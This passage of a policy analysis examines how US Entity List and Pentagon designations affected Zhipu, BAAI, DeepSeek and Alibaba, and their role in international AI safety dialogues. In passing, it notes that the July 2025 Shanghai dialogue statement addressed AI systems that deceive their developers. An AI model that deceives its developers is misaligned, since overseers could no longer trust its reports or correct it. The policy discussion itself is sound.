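The last term changes for a company already on the list, because it has already suffered the loss and a pledge can't prevent it. If the pledge also doesn't affect the company's chance of being removed, the sum reduces to B − C, and the decision depends on how the listing affected B.

The benefit of signing, B, could fall because foreign hosts may stop inviting the company, customers may avoid it whatever it promises, and journalists may treat its pledge as public relations. If B drops from 5 to 2 while C stays at 3, signing is worth −1. But B could rise, because a company with a damaged reputation may have more to gain from repairing it. If B rises to 8, signing is worth 5.

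Zhipu's behaviour is compatible with either explanation. Its chief executive's signature on the superintelligence statement suggests he still saw some benefit in such gestures, but signing had so few drawbacks that even a much smaller benefit could have justified it.

A listed company might also hope that a pledge would help it get off the list, though BIS's criteria for removal give it little basis for that hope. With L still at 40, raising the chance of removal by five percentage points would be worth 2, which would outweigh the −1 above.

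Being listed may also make it easier for a company to publish a safety framework, because it has less to fear from disclosure than an unlisted rival does. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 and has not published a framework.

### What the signatures reveal

A signature suggests that the company expected to benefit on balance, but does not show which consideration was decisive. MiniMax may have thought that signing would protect it from being put on the Entity List, or that signing would not affect that risk but would please customers abroad. It may not have considered the Entity List at all.

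Not knowing when MiniMax and 01.AI decided to sign makes this worse. If they decided after 15 January, they still thought signing was worthwhile after BIS had listed Zhipu. If they decided in November, their choice reflects what they believed before BIS had listed any signatory.

It is even harder to tell why some firms did not sign. Alibaba and DeepSeek stayed out of the Seoul commitments in May 2024, before BIS listed Zhipu, and still had not signed by late 2025. Perhaps they decided that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, or nobody asked them again after 2024, or they saw no need for a foreign pledge once they had a Chinese one.

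Counting cases cannot give an estimate of p2 either. BIS has listed one of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, but three is far too small a sample to yield a probability, and BIS's stated reason for the listing had nothing to do with the pledge. In any case, companies act on the risk they perceive, which may differ greatly from the actual risk.

Better evidence would have to come from people involved in the process, such as the British and South Korean officials who ran it. They know which Chinese companies they approached, when, and how each one replied. If several companies had been ready to sign in December 2024 and withdrew after 15 January, that would support the claim that the listing deterred them. A consistent record of refusals from before the listing would count against it.

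### Do companies sign because Beijing wants them to?

A serious objection to this reasoning is that a Chinese company may not be free to weigh its own interests. Singer points out that industry initiatives in China usually align closely with government priorities and that the ministry behind CAICT gives the domestic pledge particular weight. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute said the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. It described leaving control of very advanced AI entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

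The formula can include the government's wishes, but they may outweigh everything else, including the risk of being put on the Entity List. Suppose official approval adds 20 to the benefit in the earlier example. The chance of being listed would then have to rise from 0.10 to above 0.65 before the company refused to sign. If official disapproval instead adds 20 to the cost, the total is −18. Even a pledge that removed all risk of a listing would raise it only to −14, so the company would still refuse.

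The domestic pledge fits this account well, since 17 companies, some state-owned, endorsed it together and a think tank under a ministry then asked them for progress reports. The account explains the Seoul commitments less well, because all the companies answer to the same government, yet three signed and 14 others that signed the domestic pledge did not. Officials may have been content for a few start-ups to sign a foreign text while larger companies stayed out, but there is no public evidence that they instructed companies to do this. They may also have had no strong view and left the choice to the companies.

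If Beijing decides whether firms sign, the listing would reduce signatures mainly by changing Beijing's position, and there was little sign of that in 2025. Concordia AI reported that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called for international cooperation on AI safety at Davos on 21 January, five days after the listing took effect. The Chinese safety association debuted in Paris three weeks later, and the July pledge added a commitment to international dialogue.

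According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Beijing supports the association mainly because it wants a role in global discussions. Beijing therefore has reason to let companies sign pledges abroad, including companies that Washington has blacklisted. It has less reason to want them bound by red lines that could slow development. Such red lines are the main part of the Seoul commitments that both versions of the Chinese pledge leave out.

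## The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence: listing a host of safety dialogues

In March 2025, about ten weeks after Zhipu's listing took effect, BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute founded in 2018. BAAI develops AI models and organises meetings. It was the Chinese partner for the March 2024 dialogue where Zhipu's chief executive signed the red lines, and Western safety researchers have spoken at its annual conference. If Western guests avoid a listed host, unlisted Chinese researchers and companies also lose the chance to meet them there.

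### The rule and BAAI's reply

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added BAAI to the Entity List with effect from 25 March 2025, in a rule covering 12 organisations (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). The agency gave a fuller reason than it had for Zhipu. It found that BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation. It also said they had developed "large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes".

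That finding covers both organisations together, so it is unclear whether BIS means that BAAI made the models, the chips or both. BIS gives addresses for the two on the same floor of a Beijing building but doesn't explain how they are related. It also doesn't identify a military customer or a weapon, and this finding is as hard for outsiders to check as the one on Zhipu.

BAAI's licence terms match Zhipu's, except that BAAI also has the Footnote 4 designation, which covers certain foreign-made goods. The other ten organisations in the rule are subject to a "policy of denial", which is stricter than BAAI's presumption of denial.

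In *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*, Chen reported that BAAI called the decision a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it. BAAI said it was non-governmental and that its research was open to the world, with about 200 published models. In *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, Cheng (2025) reported that BAAI also cited its part in international dialogues on AI safety. Zhipu, by contrast, had not mentioned the Seoul commitments in its own protest. BAAI's record of hosting safety dialogues does not answer the accusation, however, because an institute can host them and also build models for an army.

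The term "non-governmental" also needs some qualification. A deputy science minister and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening of BAAI's 2023 conference, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. The mayor spoke at the 2025 conference, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). These appearances are evidence that BAAI has official support, but not that it does military work.

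Americans need no licence to attend a BAAI meeting or give a public talk there, but joint testing is harder. BAAI runs FlagEval, a platform for evaluating AI models. It had 84,433 questions in 2023, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). An American laboratory would probably need a licence to add unpublished test code to such a platform.

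### What BAAI hosted before the listing

The Safe AI Forum organised the March 2024 dialogue with BAAI. On the first day, scientists compared research plans and possible regulations, then agreed on the red lines and on measures to keep developers from crossing them. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) classifies the resulting statement as addressed mainly to governments. Three of the 24 signatories came from BAAI: its founding chairman, current chairman and director.

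The second day probably depended more on a well-connected Chinese partner. The scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, and the officials were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Lee's company joined the Seoul commitments eleven months later. There is no evidence that the meeting led to that decision, but it let Western scientists make their case directly to someone who could sign for a Chinese developer.

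BAAI's annual conference reached a much larger audience. It devoted a full day, 10 June 2023, to AI safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), which Concordia AI co-hosted. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* lists speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, alongside Chinese academics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for cooperation with China on reducing AI risks. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua discussed how countries might cooperate before an arms race began.

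A broadcaster planned to stream the main safety talks live, according to Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023). Public talks like these raise few export-control problems, so if Western speakers stopped giving them after March 2025, the law is unlikely to be the reason.

### The annual conference, 2023 to 2026

Comparing the four conferences properly requires full programmes that list each speaker's employer and show who came in person. Reports and press releases are a rough substitute. One workable rule is to count the named speakers whose careers have been mainly in North America or Europe.

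By that rule, Synced's account of 2023 yields eight. Altman, Yann LeCun of Meta and David Holz of the image-generation company Midjourney ran or worked for AI companies. The other five, including Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, were scientists known mainly for their academic work. Eight is too low for the whole event, since China Policy reports more than 200 participants, some of them online, and also mentions researchers from DeepMind, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Stability AI.

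BAAI's 2026 press release, carried as Barchart's *Unprecedented Global Momentum* (2026), named two Western guests: Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward). It also claimed more than 200 leading scholars, so the two names are a selection of the most famous guests, not a full list of Western attendees.

A fall from eight to two would therefore be misleading, and the change in who came is more informative. BAAI's 2026 release named no guest from a Western AI company, but it did mention a keynote that Altman had given three years earlier. Since BAAI was still advertising an old appearance by OpenAI's chief executive, it would surely have advertised a new one by somebody comparable. It probably had no such guest in 2026, though less senior staff from Western companies may have attended without being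 mentioned.

The pattern of in-person attendance doesn't suggest a strong deterrent. Altman spoke online in 2023 (Global Times, 2023), while researchers behind several well-known Western papers travelled to Beijing that year. Diffie came in person in 2026, more than a year after the listing, so at least one prominent American was willing to appear at a listed organisation's event.

The conferences of June 2024 and June 2025 matter most because they were the last before the listing and the first after it, but the available coverage does not show how many Western speakers came to either. LF AI & Data (2024), a Linux Foundation body for open-source AI, describes a forum that BAAI set aside for its Chinese community in 2024. A photograph in The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) shows BAAI's director on a 2024 panel with the heads of four Chinese AI companies.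 Beijing Daily covers the mayor's speech in 2025. If company staff had already stopped coming by 2024, the listing could not be the reason.

2023 was also an unusually high starting point, so some decline was likely whatever the US government did. ChatGPT was little more than six months old, and Altman was touring more than 20 countries.

BAAI has kept safety on its agenda. Its 2026 topics included AI safety, and one panel discussed AI systems that improve themselves. HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026) describes a keynote on AI safety, apparently Diffie's, but BAAI's English release lists his subject as security and trust in AI agents. Chinese uses one word for both safety and security, so a session under that heading may be about hacking rather than losing control of AI.

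### Where the dialogues went

The dialogues are better documented than the conference. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the hosts and signatories of the first four meetings. Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

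| Dialogue | Hosts or conveners | Signatories from BAAI |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Four senior scientists | 1 of 19 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, BAAI | 3 of 24 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | 2 of 31 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 0 of 32 |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | No count |

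BAAI stopped being the partner before the listing, because the next meeting was in Italy. The meetings have so far alternated between Europe and China, so the useful comparison is between the two held in China. When the dialogue returned to China four months after the listing, the Safe AI Forum worked with two Shanghai institutes instead of BAAI.

There were good reasons to choose Shanghai anyway. The dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July, and the World AI Conference opened in the city the next day. China Daily (2025) reported that the conference had more than 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) explains that the conference had become a hub for workshops and policy dialogues because so many experts were already in town. Concordia AI had also held a safety forum in Shanghai with Yoshua Bengio in July 2024. Yao, who helped found the dialogues, is dean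 of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

Those reasons explain the change of host better than they explain why nobody from BAAI signed in Shanghai. People from BAAI had signed in England and Italy, so distance was not the problem. Similarly, Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, but nobody from the company signed in Shanghai.

However, people often drop out of such meetings. Of the eleven Venice signatories from China, five signed again in Shanghai and six did not, including all three from BAAI and Zhipu. If the six had dropped out at random, the chance that they would include all three is about 12 percent. That figure probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because three of the five who returned worked for the new hosts. The other three who dropped out worked for institutions not named in the rules that listed Zhipu and BAAI.

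A missing signature also doesn't prove that someone was absent or uninvited. The Safe AI Forum knows whether it invited BAAI to Shanghai and whether lawyers influenced that decision. If it left BAAI out on legal advice, this would be a clear case of over-compliance.

### What the new hosts could replace

The Shanghai meeting was much like the Beijing one. Scientists agreed on a statement, this time about AI systems that deceive their developers, and presented it to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. They called for mandatory safety testing and for red lines that countries could verify.

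The change of host may even have brought in useful people. Nobody from CAICT, the think tank that monitors the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, had signed in Beijing, but two people from CAICT signed this time. Both hold posts in the industry alliance that launched the commitments.

Western scientists also continued to take part. Ten of the 24 Beijing signatories worked for institutions in North America or Europe, as did at least 14 of the 32 in Shanghai. IDAIS does not give employers for three other Shanghai signatories. No Western AI company had a signatory in Beijing, but Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Shanghai, as he had in Venice.

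Contact also continued elsewhere. More than 100 experts contributed to a set of research priorities at a conference in Singapore, and two Chinese scholars sat on the drafting committee, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025). British and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2025. A Safe AI Forum delegation visited Tsinghua University for a joint safety seminar in March 2026, according to the university's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

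The Wire China had predicted that BAAI's listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI risks. That looks too pessimistic for meetings, since other hosts were available within months. Organisers could switch hosts partly because China already had several institutions with foreign contacts and official support. If BIS also listed the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua, finding another Chinese host would be much harder.

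BAAI's researchers are harder to replace than its role as host. A new host can provide a room and invite officials, but it cannot speak for BAAI about its models or change how BAAI tests them.

### Travel rules and employers' policies

Employers may discourage trips to China because they worry about stolen trade secrets, laptop security or the safety of their staff. Such policies would reduce attendance at BAAI's conference even if BIS had never listed BAAI. But they should also reduce attendance in Shanghai, and the signatures there show no such fall. Russell, who works for a public American university, attended the Shanghai dialogue in person. Bowman could have signed without travelling, but his signature shows that Anthropic's policies did not keep him from taking part in a dialogue hosted in China.

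So a general ban on travel or contact is a poor explanation for BAAI's absence from the Shanghai dialogue. It could still help explain why BAAI's conference had no prominent guest from a Western AI company in 2026. An academic can usually discuss a whole project in public, while an engineer at OpenAI or Google DeepMind has to keep much of their work secret. The engineer's employer therefore has more to lose from a conversation in Beijing, whether it worries mainly about export law or competition.

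The listing and commercial rivalry would both keep company staff away from BAAI while letting academics come. Telling which was responsible would require comparing the same companies' attendance at BAAI's conference and at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the years before and after March 2025. The listing would be the likelier cause if their engineers stopped going to BAAI's conference but kept going to the Shanghai one, while rivalry or travel policy would be likelier if they stopped going to both.

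## DeepSeek and Alibaba: listings withheld and made during the trade truce

BIS listed Zhipu and BAAI in the first three months of 2025. It did not list DeepSeek, whose low-cost model had startled the technology industry that January, though an American official accused it of military ties too. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a June Reuters report published by The Straits Times, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the End-User Review Committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. According to the report, the Commerce Department had not published the additions because the administration was trying to avoid more friction with Beijing.

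### Approved but not published

After the committee votes to list a company, exporters need a licence only once BIS publishes a rule naming it, so the Commerce Department can stop the listing by not publishing the rule. If Reuters is right, Commerce has an unofficial veto over additions, in addition to the veto every voting department has over removals.

The claim that the committee approved listing DeepSeek rests on unnamed sources. BIS did not comment on the company or directly explain why it had published no updates. The gap in updates, however, is public record. The last additions before it were in a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) scheduled for publication on 9 October 2025. On 30 October, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce. By June 2026 the gap was already the longest in more than a decade, Philip Luck of the think tank CSIS told Reuters.

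When BIS added 80 organisations, including BAAI, to the Entity List in March 2025, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, called the move a "clear, resounding message", according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. But from late 2025, according to Reuters' sources, he tried to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of escalating tensions.

General slowness at BIS may have contributed. The agency promised in early 2025 to replace a Biden-era rule on access to AI chips but had not done so by June 2026. However, it had listed 80 organisations in one batch, so it was evidently able to publish listings, and the timing fits the trade explanation better.

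The backlog contained much more than AI developers. According to one source in a wire report in The Straits Times, at least 75 Chinese organisations in chipmaking, chip equipment and AI modelling had gone through the committee. Officials had also identified suppliers of Russian drones recovered in Poland, and dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said trade policy was overshadowing "a critical national security tool". Luck thought the pause was probably letting American technology reach adversaries.

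Their criticism applies less to DeepSeek than to the obscure companies. A listing helps suppliers identify buyers they might not recognise, but American chip suppliers already know DeepSeek. The general chip controls already applied to DeepSeek, as they did to Zhipu, so a listing would mainly affect less sensitive items.

### The case against DeepSeek

A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to obtain advanced chips illegally. These allegations are more specific than BIS's one sentence about Zhipu, but they too came without published evidence.

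Anthropic and OpenAI made a different accusation, that DeepSeek was extracting capabilities from their models to improve its own. Both companies compete with DeepSeek and have a commercial interest in restrictions on it, but they can also see how customers use their systems. Anthropic announced its findings in 2026, after the committee's reported vote, so the announcement cannot have been a reason for the vote.

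If the Reuters account is correct, the committee judged that both DeepSeek and Zhipu met the test for listing, and the two cases differ mainly in timing. Zhipu's entry came out in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, while DeepSeek's was still unpublished when the truce began. A Chinese executive would therefore learn little from comparing the two companies about what conduct avoids a listing.

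A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman repeated China's objection to the Entity List, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, told the newspaper that the pause in blacklisting DeepSeek, if true, was "a positive signal" and could help sustain dialogue between the US and China.

### Alibaba and the Pentagon

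On 7 October 2025, just before the truce, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Stephen Feinberg, wrote to congressional leaders that Alibaba, Baidu and six other companies belonged on the list of Chinese military companies, according to a Bloomberg report that Perfil carried in Spanish as *El Pentágono apunta a Alibaba, Baidu y BYD*. The department announced the additions eight months later, on 8 June 2026.

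The Pentagon listed two of China's leading AI developers in the same month that Reuters reported Commerce was holding back Entity List designations. One reason for the difference may be that the Pentagon has an annual deadline for its list, while Commerce has none for the Entity List. The Pentagon's list also restricts no exports, so adding companies to it puts the trade truce at less risk.

The stated grounds for the listings were thin. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes Alibaba as indirectly affiliated with the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies. It counts Alibaba as a contributor to military-civil fusion because of an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It gives the same grounds for Baidu, and neither entry mentions an AI model or an army customer.

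The second ground is awkward for companies that signed China's domestic safety pledge, including Alibaba and Baidu. CAICT, the think tank that asks signatories to report on their safety work, belongs to the same ministry. The Pentagon does not explain what the two companies' affiliation with the ministry consists of, and there is no evidence that it counted the pledge. But officials who hold ties to the ministry against a company could also come to count its cooperation with China's own safety oversight as such a tie.

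Alibaba had denied being a military company and said a place on the list would not affect its business because it does not sell to the US military, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects allegation as ‘no basis’* (2025). But a recent law barred the Pentagon from contracts with any company whose lobbyists also worked for a listed company. All of Alibaba's more than two dozen registered lobbyists withdrew after the listing, according to Engadget's *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*.

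Alibaba sued in June. Judge Eumi Lee first granted temporary relief from the lobbying restriction, then a preliminary injunction on 26 October. The injunction bars the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they do business with firms that lobby for Alibaba, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. But Alibaba remains on the Pentagon's blacklist, and the judge wants to examine the Pentagon's administrative record before deciding whether the company belongs there, according to Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026).

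In the lobbying dispute, the judge accepted that Alibaba had lost opportunities to present its views on legislation and regulation to Congress and the executive branch. Its employees could still talk to officials, but for a time it had no professional representatives in Washington who could discuss AI rules with them. The Pentagon's list thus disrupted Alibaba's contact with the US government more visibly than the Entity List has disrupted any known contact of Zhipu's.

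### Apex and the end of the gap

On 23 November 2026 BIS published its first additions to the Entity List in more than thirteen months. It listed the Singapore cloud computing company Megaspeed International, five related companies, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

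All seven need licences for any item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, according to Yeni Safak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*. BIS cited a significant risk that the firms were or could become involved in diverting advanced computing products. Global Times reported that BIS detailed no specific violation by Apex, though the test for listing does not require one.

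The documented link between Apex and Megaspeed is financial. A Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times describes a January 2024 service agreement and a prepayment of up to nearly $474 million that June. A person close to Alibaba said the purpose was to rent computing power. Megaspeed pledged shares in its Malaysian subsidiary as security, and its first Nvidia imports appeared in customs records within a week of the prepayment. It went on to buy about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and rented much of the capacity to Alibaba.

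Washington permitted such rentals at the time, and Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous," saying Apex never diverted restricted chips. That could be true even if Megaspeed smuggled some, since a customer that prepays for computing may not know where every chip ends up. But a prepayment of that size may have helped finance the purchases under investigation, which would give BIS a reason for concern even if Apex smuggled nothing. The public record doesn't show which account is right.

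Domestic pressure better explains the timing. A scandal over the ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had broken about two weeks before the listing. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had not yet listed Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Commerce listed the company ten days later. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts still wanted to know why it had taken so long.

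BIS also chose its targets fairly cautiously. It named companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand but none in mainland China, so DeepSeek and CXMT stayed off the list. Earlier in Trump's term, officials had dropped proposed restrictions on Alibaba's cloud business, according to Bloomberg. A scandal at home seems to have been able to outweigh the wish to avoid friction with Beijing, at least when the listed firms were outside China.

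Apex buys computing capacity and is not known to develop models. Its listing does not cover Alibaba's AI researchers, so an American laboratory can still send them a test set without a licence if the ordinary export rules permit it.

### What the Affiliates Rule would change

The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the Affiliates Rule, now suspended, to stop listed companies from escaping their restrictions by setting up new subsidiaries. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) requires exporters applying the rule's 50 percent ownership test to count indirect as well as direct ownership, and to add together the stakes of several listed owners.

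The table applies the test to some examples. All the ownership stakes in the first four rows are invented.

| Company | While the rule is suspended | If the rule returns |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted subsidiary, 60 percent Zhipu | Zhipu's listing does not apply | Zhipu's listing applies |
| Joint safety institute, 30 percent Zhipu and 20 percent BAAI | Neither listing applies | Restrictions apply, because the stakes add up to 50 percent |
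| Company half owned by the subsidiary in the first row | Zhipu's listing does not apply | Zhipu's listing applies |
| Start-up, 40 percent Zhipu | Zhipu's listing does not apply | No automatic restriction, but a warning sign |
| Alibaba, the ultimate owner of Apex | Apex's listing does not apply | No automatic restriction, since the rule does not extend to owners |

The rule would cover the company in the third row even though Zhipu's economic share of it would be only 30 percent, because ownership by a company that is itself restricted through its owners also counts. The joint institute would face the stricter of its two owners' licence terms.

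An American university would have to find out who owns a partner, as well as search the list for the partner's name. BIS can penalise an unlawful export even if the sender made an honest mistake. If the sender cannot work out how much of a company is owned by listed parties, it must resolve that question, obtain a licence or find an applicable exemption before it sends anything. This would be a heavy burden for a small safety group working with a Chinese start-up whose shareholders are not public, and the group might well drop the project.

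The End-User Review Committee can exempt an affiliate that poses no significant risk of passing goods to its listed owner. In principle, a safety institute partly owned by Zhipu could apply. But an exemption modifies an entry on the list, and modifying an entry requires a unanimous vote.

The rule took effect at the end of September 2025. After the truce, BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. The extension adds only two months, so anyone planning a longer project with an affiliate of a listed company has to allow for the rule's return.

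### Export controls and the AI dialogue

The truce affected the Affiliates Rule and, if Reuters' sources are right, new listings. But when the US and China agreed to talk about AI risks, they did not publicly link those talks to export controls.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September 2026 during broader economic and trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the leaders' summit in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

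US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the American side had taken all export controls that were national security issues "off the table" in the trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry listed eight results of the summit, including the AI dialogue, and did not mention export controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found the omission strange because Xi had regularly raised export controls with Joe Biden. Chan attributes it to China's growing confidence that it can make its own chips.

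Public summaries leave out much of what leaders say, so Xi may have raised the controls anyway. He may also have had less need to, since Beijing already had part of what it might have asked for. By September, Commerce had published no Entity List additions for eleven months, and the Affiliates Rule was on hold.

Beijing evidently did not treat every American blacklist as a reason to refuse talks. The Chinese government protested when the Pentagon listed Alibaba, Baidu and dozens of others in June, but still agreed to the AI dialogue three and a half months later. It is harder to judge whether it would have agreed if the US had put DeepSeek on the Entity List, since that would have carried real trade restrictions.

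Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November a speech in which Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Two days later he complained that Commerce had not listed Megaspeed. He apparently saw no conflict between pursuing the dialogue and seeking a listing, and chip smuggling has little to do with how a developer tests its models.

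Paul Triolo, the consultant quoted earlier, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a channel for reporting AI incidents would probably need technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutions. If Beijing chose experts from BAAI or Zhipu, American engineers would face the usual licence limits on sharing unpublished methods with them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, so an exemption for such exchanges would be an ambitious request.

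### Bills that push for listings

The most relevant bill in Congress, Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly copy American models by querying them at scale. It would then prompt officials to consider putting them on the Entity List or imposing other sanctions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The bill would not require the Commerce Department to list particular companies, although Congress could pass a law that did. An amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would also let the Commerce Secretary add certain other countries.

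The bill had still not become law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. Her safety argument for listings was that denying Chinese laboratories access to American advances would give the United States time to develop its own models safely. This argument concerns the safety of American models and would apply to a Chinese laboratory no matter how well it tested its own models.

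In April 2026 the House China committee prepared a report asking Congress to have the Commerce Department evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for listing. Only MiniMax had signed the Seoul commitments, fourteen months earlier. The committee treated all three alike because its complaint was about model copying. Signing gave MiniMax no visible protection, though the committee's stated case didn't hold it against the company.

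Other proposals would use different powers. Senator Rick Scott's bill would order a one-year security investigation of DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies, which could lead to a ban under telecommunications rules, according to *US Bill Targets Chinese Tech Giants DeepSeek, Unitree Over Security* (2026). A bill from Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner would have BIS review whether American subsidiaries of listed companies can obtain products that their parents cannot, as Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes* explains. The Affiliates Rule would not apply to those subsidiaries because it covers only foreign companies.

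### Did anyone weigh safety?

None of the public reasons in these cases concerns a company's safety practices. The allegations against DeepSeek are about the military, chips and copying; the Pentagon cited Alibaba's state ties; and BIS cited the risk that Apex would divert chips. The End-User Review Committee meets in private, so a member could have raised safety, but nothing in the outcomes suggests this. Zhipu, which is on the list, received better grades than DeepSeek, which is not, in every edition of the AI Safety Index covered above.

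American developers complain that Chinese users are making "less safe imitation versions" of their products, Bloomberg reported. A Chinese company might be able to answer that complaint by testing its model thoroughly and publishing the results, but good results would not be a defence under the Huizenga bill, which targets the act of copying.

### A threat compared with an actual listing

A threatened listing has no legal effect until BIS publishes a rule. Until then, American researchers can deal with DeepSeek under the same export rules that apply to any other unlisted Chinese developer. They may need no licence to send DeepSeek unpublished test code that would require one for Zhipu, which is listed.

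The threat of a listing can still discourage longer projects, because it can come without notice. A university might send DeepSeek one set of test results but hesitate to plan two years of joint work and hire people for it. As a sensible compromise, the university could divide the project into short stages and plan to publish the tools, so that the work could continue if DeepSeek were listed halfway through.

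The behaviour of Alibaba's lobbyists is some evidence that people respond more to a formal designation than to reports that one may be coming. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the Pentagon had found against the company, yet more than two dozen lobbyists were still registered to represent it when the designation came in June, and all of them then left. The evidence is limited because the law that made them choose between clients was also new, and The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting* links their departure to that law taking effect. The lobbyists also had defence clients to lose. Safety researchers face no such choice, so they may react less sharply to a designation, or they may avoid a company much earlier because they have less to gain from the contact.

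DeepSeek's own record provides little evidence of an effect. It did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 questionnaire, but the institute stopped collecting evidence in June, the month Reuters revealed the committee's vote, and DeepSeek had already been less open than Zhipu before then. A fairer test would compare DeepSeek's contacts with foreign researchers in the year before the Reuters report and the year after. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because other fears of listing arose during the second year. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes wider fears from August 2026 that Washington would list Chinese open-weight developers for copying, which could affect several of DeepSeek's rivals as well.

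Reuters reported that the administration held back DeepSeek's listing for the sake of relations with Beijing. That gave DeepSeek a reason to stay on good terms with its own government but no new reason to cooperate with foreign safety researchers. In theory, threatening to list a company gives Washington more influence over it than listing it does, because the company can still avoid the penalty. Officials could have told DeepSeek that they would take account of independent testing or a published safety framework, but Reuters reported no such offer.

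## Removing a listing to restore cooperation: a Chinese police institute and India's nuclear laboratories

The US government has removed organisations from the Entity List to gain cooperation in other fields. In November 2023 it removed a Chinese police laboratory so that China would resume joint work against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. In January 2025 it removed three Indian nuclear bodies to make joint research easier, in the same rule that added Zhipu.

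### The Institute of Forensic Science

The institute belongs to China's Ministry of Public Security. Accounts date its listing to May or June 2020. *Commerce Department Adds Thirty Three Companies to the Entity List* (Dayanim, Drimmer and colleagues, 2020) explains that BIS announced a batch of listings on 22 May but formalised them only on 5 June.

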